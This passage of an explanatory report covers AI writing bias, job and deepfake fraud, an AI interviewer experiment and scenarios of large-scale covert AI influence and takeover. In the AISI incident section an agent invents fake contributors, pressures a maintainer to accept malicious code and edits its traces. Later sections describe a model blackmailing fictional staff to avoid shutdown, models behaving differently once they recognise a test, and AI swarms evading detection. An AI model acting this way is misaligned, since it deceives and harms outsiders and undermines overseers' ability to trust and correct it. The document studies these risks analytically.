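These experiments measured only short-term effects on people writing a brief text for a researcher, so the results may not apply to a novelist writing about a man on death row. A novelist who worked with a biased assistant for a year would see far more suggestions, but she would also have time to reject them and revise. We can't tell from these experiments which would matter more.

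A model can also distort people's writing without anyone intending it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that AI assistance made the writers of political paragraphs seem more opinionated to readers. The results are compatible because the first concerns the position an essay takes and the second concerns the impression its author makes, but they suggest that the direction of the distortion depends on the task. The 2,939 writers in the second study objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew it was distorted.

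### What audiences are owed

A defender of AI in art could reply that every collaborator influences the work. Editors cut chapters and producers rewrite choruses, and nobody calls the result a fraud. George Eliot's novels are no worse for being published under an invented name. On this view, audiences are entitled to good work but not to details about its maker, so anyone who enjoyed The Velvet Sundown in June received what they were owed.

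An artist can stay silent about her life without deceiving anyone, but The Velvet Sundown's audience got a false biography. How much that matters depends on what people value the work for. It hardly matters for music played while cooking, but a widow who plays a song at her husband's funeral because she thinks the singer wrote it in mourning has good reason to complain. Readers make a similar distinction when they accept an invented story in a novel but not in a memoir.

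Deezer's survey suggests that many people care how much of the work a person did. While 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use it to create a full track with little human involvement. And 80% wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. These answers are evidence against the claim that audiences care only about the result, although wanting to know something does not establish a right to be told.

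Human collaborators also influence the work, but a songwriter who has worked for years with a producer who likes sad endings knows this and can allow for it. Most of the people with a biased assistant did not realise that it was biased. This difference may matter less than it seems, because warning people about the bias did not protect them, and knowing her producer's taste may not protect the songwriter either.

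A better reason to treat human and AI partners differently is that human partners, such as producers, disagree with one another. Suppose 10,000 writers each have a human partner who shifts their opinion half a point on a five-point scale, in a random direction. Most of these shifts cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves by about 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005 points. If all 10,000 use an assistant with the same bias, the average moves by the full half-point. The example exaggerates the contrast, since human partners follow fashions and writers use several different models. But Abdulhai and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they compared human and language-model revisions of essays from 2021. The human revisions were smaller and went in various directions, while the models shifted the meaning strongly in a common direction, even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

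A dominant publisher or radio station can also push many artists in the same direction, but the artists can see what it accepts and rejects, and can discuss this with each other. The supplier of a writing assistant could change the assistant's hidden instructions overnight, for its own purposes or for a paying sponsor, and the suggestions given to every writer who used it would then reflect different opinions.

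## AI as recruiter and as colleague

A writer loses little by rejecting her assistant's suggestion, but an applicant who refuses a recruiter's request may lose the job. People can comply with recruiters and colleagues without feeling any affection for them. An applicant complies because she hopes to be hired, and an employee because the request seems to come from someone entitled to make it or because he routinely handles similar ones.

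These roles also make intrusive requests look normal. A romance-baiting scammer needs weeks of friendship before he can mention investments, because friends have no ordinary reason to handle each other's savings. A fake recruiter can ask within days for a passport scan, a bank account number, a skills test or the installation of a video program, because real employers ask for all of these. A fake colleague can ask for a payment, system access or approval of a change, and either impostor's request may be worded exactly like a genuine one.

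### From the advertisement to the demand

Axios' *How fraudsters are duping job applicants* (2025) follows a woman called Sally who believed that Socure, an identity verification company, had hired her as an executive assistant. The fraud had four steps:

1. Sally found the job on a legitimate job board. Socure really was hiring for it, but scammers had posted a duplicate of the listing, and she answered theirs.
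2. Someone contacted her on Microsoft Teams under the name of a real member of Socure's human resources staff. The email address ended in "socure.team", which looks like something a company might use.
3. She had a video call with a fake hiring manager.
4. She received a job offer with a forged appointment memo.

Scammers posing as recruiters can ask for financial information after making a job offer, because a new employee expects paperwork. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) describes how scammers exploited an advertisement for an engineer at The Markup, an American news organisation that covers technology. They set up an email address similar to The Markup's and sent jobseekers technical tests bearing its logo, with a link to the real advertisement. Anyone who completed the test got a contract signed by someone claiming to be the chief executive. The scammers then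 asked for financial information, which they said they needed to issue payments. The test probably helped the fraud, because an offer is easier to believe after an hour of work that seems to have earned it. Losowsky doesn't report that anyone lost money.

Other scammers ask for a fee. *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they're costing Americans millions* (Munis, 2026) describes Vanessa Goodman, who works in technology sales and had announced on LinkedIn that she was looking for work. People posing as recruiters for Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks took her résumé and sent an offer letter. They said she needed supporting documents, which a third party would prepare for $800, and that the employer would later refund the fee. Goodman had recognised the fraud and was playing along to see how far it would go. When her payment didn't go through, the scammers set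 deadlines and rang her late at night.

A scammer can also tailor a fake job to the victim. Above the Law's *They Stole My Identity to Run an Executive Job Scam* (2026) warns about job descriptions that match a person's LinkedIn profile suspiciously well. In that fraud, a target called Charles searched for the job he had been offered at Intel and found it had never existed. A language model could write a tailored description for every name on a list, though a person could also write one in a few minutes.

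### How much people lose

The best American figures on job scams come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FBI. In 2024 people reported more than 105,000 job scams to the FTC, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and reported losses of over $513 million (FTC, 2025). In the first half of 2025, reports rose another 19% from a year earlier and losses came to almost $300 million, according to *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common* (Merritt, 2025). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,688 complaints of employment fraud in 2025, with losses of $362.9 million.

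The two agencies' totals can't be added, because some victims report to both. They also imply different average losses, about $4,900 per report to the FTC in 2024 and $14,700 per complaint to the FBI in 2025, possibly because people who have lost a lot are more likely to go to the FBI. Neither average describes a typical victim, since some people report a scam that cost them nothing and a few lose their savings. Roger Grimes, an adviser at the security company KnowBe4 whom Munis interviewed, says scammers usually want between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

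Reports of job scams in Australia rose by 102.4% in 2025, but they peaked in June and then fell until December, according to HCAMag's *Job and employment scams doubled in 2025*.

### Whether the scammers used AI

It is unclear how much of the fraud behind these losses involved AI. The FBI marked 22,364 of its 2025 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all the losses reported to it. Employment fraud accounts for almost $13 million of this, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI describes that category as applicants who use deepfakes or disguised voices to get into company networks, so the figure is of little use for measuring fraud by fake recruiters. The figures also depend on complaints that refer to AI, which victims who never suspected AI can't do, so the true share could be much higher.

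Security companies give far higher estimates. Grimes told Munis that more than 80% of phishing attempts (messages that trick people into giving up information or access) use AI. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that AI-enabled scams were 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones. Both companies sell protection against fraud. The Chainalysis figure also doesn't show that AI made the scams more profitable, because the richest gangs may have been the first to adopt it.

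The individual cases don't show whether the scammers used AI either. Losowsky supposes that AI would make such scams easy to produce, but has no evidence that these scammers used it. CPA Practice Advisor's *Employment Seekers and Businesses Navigate Rise in AI-Fueled Fake Job Postings* describes scammers who impersonated a Minnesota staffing firm in text messages with glossy pictures of smiling women, all called Emma Smith. The pictures could be AI-generated or stock photographs. Sally's hiring manager may have been a deepfake or an accomplice with a webcam.

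There is better evidence of AI use in romance-baiting scams, because workers inside the compounds said they used ChatGPT. Job scammers probably use it too, since they also need to write fluent messages in a foreign language. But correct grammar doesn't prove that AI wrote a message, and a victim who assumes that every fake recruiter is an AI may trust the next scammer if they seem human.

### An AI interviewer that introduces itself

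Some employers openly use AI to interview applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this with real jobs at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

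The AI, called Anna, interviewed job applicants by telephone. Speech recognition software turned the applicant's words into text, a language model wrote the next question, and a third program read it aloud. Anna and the human recruiters followed the same guide, which began with practical matters such as location and working hours and moved on to career goals and experience. Anna said at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. After the applicant took a test of language and reasoning, a recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and scores and decided whether to offer a job.

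| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Topics covered, on average | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Offers that applicants accepted | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Willingness to recommend the company, from 1 to 10 | 8.97 | 8.84 |
| Survey respondents who felt discriminated against because of gender | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Anna's applicants were 12% more likely to receive an offer, or about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These figures include everyone assigned to Anna, even the 5% who ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose interviews had technical problems. Most of the company's recruiters (61%) had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

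One weakness is that the recruiters knew who had conducted each interview. They judged their own interviews in one group and Anna's in the other, and may have been more lenient about interviews they had not conducted. But lower standards should have produced worse hires, and applicants who accepted an offer after an interview with Anna were slightly more likely than the others to still be employed a month later. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that these hires were also no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study, which is a reason to replicate the study elsewhere.

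The jobs were entry-level, and interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured recruitment best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. The survey figures are less certain than the hiring figures, because only 14% of the applicants sent the survey completed it.

### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked Anna. Wenger and colleagues found the opposite, with a majority choosing to receive empathy from a human. The participants and countries differ too much for a direct comparison, but the roles may explain part of the difference, since someone whose father has died wants another person to care, while someone applying to a call centre mainly wants to get through the interview.

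Convenience probably mattered a lot, because Anna could call at any hour, including straight after the invitation. The way the company offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. Applicants who applied online and did not answer the invitation in time got a call from Anna, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Of the online applicants who chose, 82% chose the AI. Among people who came to a recruitment centre, where a human recruiter asked the question, a smaller majority of 69% did. The gap could reflect Anna's explanation, the smaller benefit of flexible scheduling to people already at the centre, or some reluctance to tell a recruiter they would rather talk to a machine.

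Applicants may unintentionally reveal something about their ability when they choose between Anna and a person. Those who chose Anna scored slightly lower on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. If employers noticed the pattern, they could hold the choice against an applicant, even one who thought she was only picking a convenient time. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research on this signal.

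The experiment shows that an AI can conduct a recruiter's interviews without pretending to be a person. Anna never hid that it was an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether concealment would have made applicants more or less forthcoming. Anna also got applicants to give more of the information recruiters use. That helps both sides in an honest interview, but an interviewer with a hidden purpose could use the same skill to draw out information an applicant had no reason to share. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation can go beyond what the applicant consented to.

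### Applicants who are not who they say they are

Employers can also be deceived. Within twelve hours of advertising its engineering job, The Markup received more than 400 applications, and Losowsky found that many shared phone numbers, email addresses or résumé designs. When asked why they wanted to work there, applicants gave answers that followed nearly the same four-sentence pattern, and a few answers contained the words "ChatGPT says". One applicant claimed to have built The Markup's website.

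Most employers would probably forgive an engineer for hidden AI assistance such as having ChatGPT polish her application, but a fake applicant is more serious. Losowsky interviewed one promising candidate by video after a professional contact confirmed that a man of that name had worked for him and recommended him highly. The candidate said that he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, that he liked the weather there, and that it was freezing that day. The temperature in Morrisville was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky then showed a screenshot of the call to his contact, who said it was not the man he had employed. Someone had evidently used a real engineer's name and work history, but nothing suggests that the face in the video was AI-generated.

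A deepfake applicant goes further and replaces his face or voice during the interview. But a false applicant may need little AI. In 2024 KnowBe4, the company that Grimes advises, disclosed that it had hired a remote software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. He had passed four video interviews, and the company discovered the problem when his work laptop began loading malicious software. The employer risks more than a wasted salary, because a new employee gets access to its systems on the first day.

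### The Arup video call

The best-known impersonation of colleagues by video happened at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. A finance employee received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected fraud until he joined a video conference and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other people he recognised. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

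Hong Kong police concluded that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, which the fraudsters had probably made in advance from public recordings of the real people. The employee introduced himself but hardly talked with the others, who gave him instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. The fraudsters themselves then followed up with messages. The software therefore only had to make a few familiar faces and voices convincing for long enough to overcome his suspicion, without having to hold or understand a conversation.

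The employee was right that humans were instructing him but wrong about which ones, so this was not a case of concealed AI. An AI label would have exposed the fraud only because his real superiors were not AIs. Seeing several apparent colleagues may also have made the fraud more convincing. He might have called back to check an order from one person on a bad line, but to doubt a whole meeting he would have had to suppose that everyone there was fake or part of the fraud.

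### Voice and video since Arup

In a similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of its executives and transferred more than $499,000, according to the police there. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, and the police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment.

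In 2025 the FBI warned about a campaign that impersonated senior American officials using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials themselves, so the impostors were posing as colleagues. Voice messages suit this fraud because listeners don't expect to interrupt or ask questions. Listeners in Li and colleagues' study could usually recognise the AI voices, but someone who hears a message in a familiar voice has a reason to think about the person and the request instead of the sound.

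In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals obtain a payment by posing as someone a business deals with, such as a manager or supplier, or by taking over that person's account. Losses totaled $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, more than eight times the average for employment fraud. Employees can send far more of a company's money than jobseekers can send of their own. Most of these frauds need no deepfake, because an email from the right address is often enough. Cases with synthetic faces are the best documented partly because they are the most remarkable, and they shouldn't be taken as typical.

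### An agent that invented contributors

In all these frauds a person decided to deceive someone, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a software developer without being asked to. *Incident Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what happened. AISI was testing how well language models could solve cybersecurity challenges on a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

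In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a *maintainer* decides whether to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

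The agent's false identities were meant to pass as normal open-source contributors, which did not require the maintainer to like any of them. Open-source developers often collaborate with people they know only by a username, and several contributors asking for the same change can look like ordinary demand for it.

AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. The 21% is not the chance that Mythos 5 will behave this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

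AISI's findings show that a current model can invent people and use them against a real person without being told to deceive, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. The test conditions encouraged this behavior, since the agent had open internet access, the filters were off and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in some runs it broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

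It is also unclear whether the agent distinguished the maintainer from a character in the exercise. The technical report, which Willison quotes, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people". Targets in a simulated network are normally fictional, so the agent may have treated the whole internet as part of the exercise. That would weaken the case for calling the behaviour malicious, but it would not have protected the maintainer.

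Nearly everything known about the incident comes from AISI, which ran the test and had its own mistakes to explain. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but it published a technical report and plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### A false identity that nobody ordered

A false contributor's code is equally harmful to the maintainer whether a criminal or an AI agent is behind it, but the difference matters a great deal for prevention.

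A person who impersonates a finance officer knows that he is lying, chooses his victim and expects to profit. Police can look for him, banks can freeze his accounts, the company whose AI he uses can cut off his access, and the threat of prison may deter others. None of this applies directly to an agent. AISI's staff wanted the challenge solved and had no use for a corrupted software project. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the agent pursuing its task. The people who can prevent such deception are those who train the model, write its instructions and decide what it can access.

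Organisations that deploy AI agents may not know that the agents are doing something they should prevent. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system. A company that gives an agent a difficult goal, an email account and the freedom to choose its methods could learn from a stranger's complaint that the agent has been posing as three of its customers. The company would have known that it was using an AI, which the stranger did not, but not what the AI was doing in its name.

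One objection is that the distinction will not last, because criminals will also give agents broad goals and let them choose the methods. A fraudster who tells an agent to "get this change approved" has not ordered any particular lie, but he is still to blame because he wanted the result the lie was meant to achieve. Cases where a careless operator gives an innocent instruction are harder, because blame depends on what the operator should have foreseen. After AISI's report, operators will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to do this.

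### What stopped the failed attempts

| Attempt | What the impostor wanted | What went wrong for the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Fake University of Arkansas recruiter | The applicant to install a supposed Teams update | She checked her own Teams app, the staff directory and the email domain |
| Fake Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks recruiters | An $800 fee | The name on the payment account did not match, and the payments failed |
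| The Markup's video candidate | A job | He was wrong about the local weather, and a past employer did not recognise him |
| Singapore deepfake call | A further $1.4 million | The second request made the director suspicious |
| Mythos 5's invented contributors | Approval of malicious code | The maintainer identified the code as malicious |

In the first case, which Munis reports, an instructional design manager named Mary Ann Morrison had applied for a job at the university and received a polite invitation to an interview on Teams. The link prompted her to update the program, but the app on her computer showed no update. She then looked for the recruiter in the university's directory and found nobody by that name.

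The successful checks in the table either used information from sources the impostor did not control, such as a directory or a former employer, or examined the request itself. No one stopped the fraud by proving that a message or face came from an AI. Morrison found the email colder than she expected from a recruiter, but its tone alone would not have settled anything. The maintainer could see what the code would do, so he or she did not need to know whether the contributors existed. Examining the request works just as well when an honest colleague has made a mistake.

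Video calls were a much worse check. Above the Law advises people to confirm an identity through an official website, a live video call and a confirmed business domain before paying. But Sally had a video call, and so did the Arup employee, who was rightly suspicious until the call. An impostor who sets up the call controls the link and the faces on the screen. Grimes recommends ringing the person back on a number from the company's own website, which is safer.

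Suspicion alone is also weak protection. Grimes says most of the scam victims he has talked to felt something was wrong. They went ahead because the job was attractive, and scammers add deadlines to make checking feel like a risk. The pressure is worse for someone who has been unemployed for six months, or for a junior employee who would have to ask the chief financial officer to prove who he is.

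These cases can't show how reliable any check is, because people tell journalists about frauds they saw through, and there is no count of applicants who looked in the directory and were deceived anyway. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded to the incident by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. A second reviewer would help, provided that reviewer isn't another fake identity created by the agent. Companies can arrange this more easily than open-source projects, where a maintainer may be an unpaid volunteer reviewing strangers' code.

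## Whether many small deceptions could add up to large-scale influence

The agent in AISI's test needed one particular maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. Someone who controlled a million AI companions, advisers and colleagues could afford a great many refusals. Several writers on AI safety worry that influence of this kind, spread over many ordinary relationships, could change a whole society. The argument has five premises:

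1. An AI can hold a trusted role unrecognised.
2. People who trust the holder of a role will do what it asks.
3. One system can hold very many such roles at once.
4. Whoever controls the system, or the system itself, can point all these roles in one direction.
5. Existing checks would not notice.

If all five premises are true of the same system at the same time, covert influence on a large scale is feasible, whether or not anyone is attempting it. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

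"Unrecognised" has to cover hidden purposes as well as concealed AI, so the argument also applies to users of openly labelled companion apps.

### Where the scenario comes from

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asked what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow humanity. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need property where they were safe from shutdown. They could use manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit human allies, who would rent the property for them.

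Recruiting people is only one step in this scenario, and the AI systems need relatively few helpers. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the systems had a hostile aim, and by "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not subtly manipulating them. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that he leaves out the likely geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

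In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower loss of control that could happen even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces people wherever it is cheaper or better, that dependence weakens and people lose influence. AI companions could become people's coworkers, advisers, romantic partners and therapists, because they can offer unlimited affection and patience, which few people can easily get from other humans. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this would obviously be bad in itself, but they expect it to leave people less able to steer their culture.

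Their scenario could happen even if every AI were labelled, because it does not depend on concealment. It therefore gives little support to an argument about covert influence, though it explains why people might hand over so many roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to making the five-premise argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a personalised agent that gets to know someone over years and uses what it learns to shape all of their opinions. He thinks models much more powerful than today's could probably brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that current models already have a strong psychological hold on some users, such as those who develop delusions or fall in love with a chatbot.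 But a chatbot that feeds someone's delusion has not led them to a belief that somebody else chose, as a propagandist would need it to.

In the political version of this scenario, groups of AI agents pose as ordinary members of a community. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. They think one adversary could run thousands of these personas. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the components were emerging, but nobody had shown that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. Its definition of a swarm excludes sets of fake personas that people still direct.

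### Four possible controllers

How plausible each premise is depends on who controls the system.

| Controller | What it might want | How it gets the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Money | Contacts strangers under false names |
| Company | Longer use, sales or favourable opinions | Already supplies companions and assistants that people chose |
| State | Loyalty at home, division abroad | Runs false accounts or puts pressure on companies |
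| AI system acting on its own aims | Whatever its training or its task led it to pursue | Uses roles that people gave it, or invents identities |

Of the four, only fraudsters are known to run a large business on false relationships, and they mostly use human typists. Amodei worries more about states. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He warns that the companies could use their products to brainwash their users. His company competes with Chinese developers, so there is reason for some caution about the order, but he has no obvious interest in including his own industry.

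Evidence about AI systems with aims of their own comes mainly from tests. In one lab experiment that Amodei describes, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Models from other leading developers often did the same. This experiment and AISI's test both show that a model can pressure people without being told to, but neither shows a model pursuing one plan through thousands of friendships. Amodei rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people.

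### Whether the deception would last

Volunteers in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* believed an AI was a person for seven days, but a friendship can last for decades. To keep the text short enough for the model to process before every reply, a program wrote a new prompt each morning containing the agent's life story, its plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. A summary can omit a detail that a friend would remember, though the volunteers forgave such lapses. A fraudster doesn't need the deception to last for years, because senior staff take over once the victim trusts the persona. A company that labels its companion as AI doesn't have to maintain a human identity for it.

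Large-scale concealment is also vulnerable to suspicion. Once the volunteers knew that one partner was an AI, nearly all of them could tell which. One well-publicised case could lead a million people to question in the same week whether their online friends are human, and many of them might guess correctly.

### From a small favour to a major act

The volunteers installed a harmless app, a much smaller step than emptying a savings account or renting servers for a stranger. Most of the opinion change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had also faded months later.

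Victims of romance-baiting scams hand over their savings, so trust built through text can lead people to take major actions. Scammers work up to this gradually, often letting the victim withdraw a small profit before pressing for more. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, people still handle this stage, which requires improvisation and a close reading of the victim's emotions. Nobody has shown that an AI can carry it out alone.

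How much this matters depends on how many people the controller needs. If a system has N relationships and a share p of those people will comply with its requests, it can expect N × p of them to act. With a million relationships, it would gain 100 helpers even if only one person in 10,000 would rent a server for an online friend, and that might be plenty for Karnofsky's scenario. A fraudster can also profit when p is tiny, especially because he can drop unpromising victims early.

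An election is different, because a controller who wants to change the result has to move many people the same way. Suppose the same million people belong to an electorate of 50 million who all vote, and the system persuades 2% of the million (a guess) to switch from one leading party to the other. Those 20,000 switchers would change the margin by 40,000 votes, or 0.08% of the total, which would decide only a very close election.

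Propaganda that reaches many people doesn't necessarily influence them. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They respond that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human workers limited how fast it could write and adapt. Studying posts in a feed is also a much weaker test of influence than studying a companion who talks to someone every night. Even so, given this result, anyone who predicts a large effect needs evidence for it.

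### What one relationship costs

Companies already run single AI systems that fill very many roles. Character.AI, XiaoIce and Replika each had millions of active users, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Fraudsters and foreign states usually have to create each relationship themselves, so the cost of running each one matters more to them.

Suppose an AI companion sends 200 replies a day. For each one, the model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation and writes 50. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* gives the same prices for the newer model. The daily cost is then:

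- Reading: 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 tokens, or $2.00
- Writing: 200 × 50 = 10,000 tokens, or $0.10
- Total: $2.10, or about one cent per reply

Nearly all the cost is for processing input, because the model has to reprocess the instructions and conversation history before each short reply. The total varies considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| As above | $2.10 |
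| A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.05 |
| Nine-tenths of the reading comes from a cache | $0.68 |
| Three model calls of the same size for each reply | $6.30 |
| 20 replies a day | $0.21 |

A cache stores text the model has already processed so the model can reuse it cheaply. The third row uses Anthropic's prices of $0.20 per million tokens to reuse stored text and $4 per million to store new text for an hour.

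The fourth row is closer to how the WhatsApp agent worked, because the agent made separate model calls for tasks such as deciding whether to restart a quiet conversation. The $2.10 figure also leaves out the cost of software, staff, video calls, and contacting people who never answer the first message. Fake profiles add to the cost, since scam workers often set them up using identities bought for $70 to $100 each.

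A million relationships at $2.10 a day would cost about $767 million a year. A large state could pay that, and a companion company can pass the cost on to its subscribers. A fraudster has to recover the cost from his victims. Sixty days of conversation would cost him $126 per relationship, so if each successful fraud brought in $20,000, one success in about 160 relationships would cover the cost of the model.

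Even so, insiders in scam operations said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. If a worker types 600 messages a day across dozens of chats, the same number of replies from a model would cost about $6.30, and a syndicate that holds people captive may spend less than that a day on each worker. But the insiders spoke in late 2024 and 2025, and both the models and their prices have changed since.

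### Other friends and rival systems

An AI companion that recommends a bad investment competes with the user's sister, her bank and whatever she reads. This is probably the main reason most people would resist a single bad adviser. Scammers know it, and they move promising targets to private messaging apps partly to begin isolating them. People who turn to a companion because they are lonely may have nobody else to ask.

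Opinions that seem independent may also come from one source. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could create a false consensus, in which many apparently independent people agree. A crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently, but people tend to adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. In private life, a woman might check her companion's advice with an assistant that runs on the same model, or with a sister who has just asked that assistant, so the second opinion may not be independent of the first.

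Rival systems could pull people in different directions, for example if one companion favours the government and another the opposition. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AI systems would not help if the systems were willing to coordinate against people. But this assumes that the systems would push in the same direction, which is what the argument has to establish. Amodei gives a better reason for concern, which is that companies train their models by similar methods and may build them on a very small number of base models, so many systems could go wrong in the same way.

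Models can share a fault without pushing people in the same direction. If every model flatters its users, many people will become too sure of themselves, but about different things. To move them all towards one party or product, the models would need the same bias on that subject, the same hidden instruction, or a way to coordinate. A single company can give the same hidden instruction to all its AI companions at once. It is much harder to see how rival companies' systems would come to share one unless a state forced them to.

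Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because honest groups can't use deception, and outrage and fear spread faster online than civil argument. The second reason applies mainly to public feeds, since a private companion gains no wider audience by making someone angry. Fraud does not cancel out either, because two gangs that target the same widower take more of his money than one would.

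### Whether anyone would notice

Platforms generally look for coordinated accounts by checking whether their activity is too similar to be a coincidence. AI agents that vary their slang, pictures and posting times can avoid such checks, and outsiders cannot see private conversations to compare them. Schroeder and colleagues add that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that earn platforms money, which gives platforms less incentive to remove the accounts.

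But the scale that makes the scheme powerful also makes it hard to keep secret. If each relationship has a probability d of being exposed, independently of the others, then

P(no exposure) = (1 − d)ᴺ

If each relationship has a one in 10,000 chance of being exposed, a system with 1,000 relationships has about a 90% chance of avoiding any exposure. A system with a million is almost certain to be exposed, about 100 times on average. It could then stay hidden only if nobody connected the cases. That could happen for a while, because a hundred complaints about a strange online friend, made to police forces in different countries, don't look like a single campaign.

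Exposure would not necessarily stop it. Romance-baiting scams are widely known, yet *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are caught. Fraudsters therefore don't need the fifth premise to hold, as long as each new victim doesn't recognise the fraud. A company has more to lose, because its users can leave and its staff can talk to journalists. Outsiders can also test its product, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, but a bias that appeared only with certain users, or only in the week before an election, would be much harder to find this way.

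If an AI system pursued its own aims, its developer would have the first chance to catch it, but the developer's tests may not be enough. Amodei reports that in some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal state so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any takeover, but compares it to a revolution, in which people can move quickly from peace to open fighting once they see a chance of success. AISI caught its own agents because its security staff were watching outgoing data. Nobody watches a private conversation between a companion and its user in that way, and most users would object if somebody did.

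## Whether telling people it is an AI protects them

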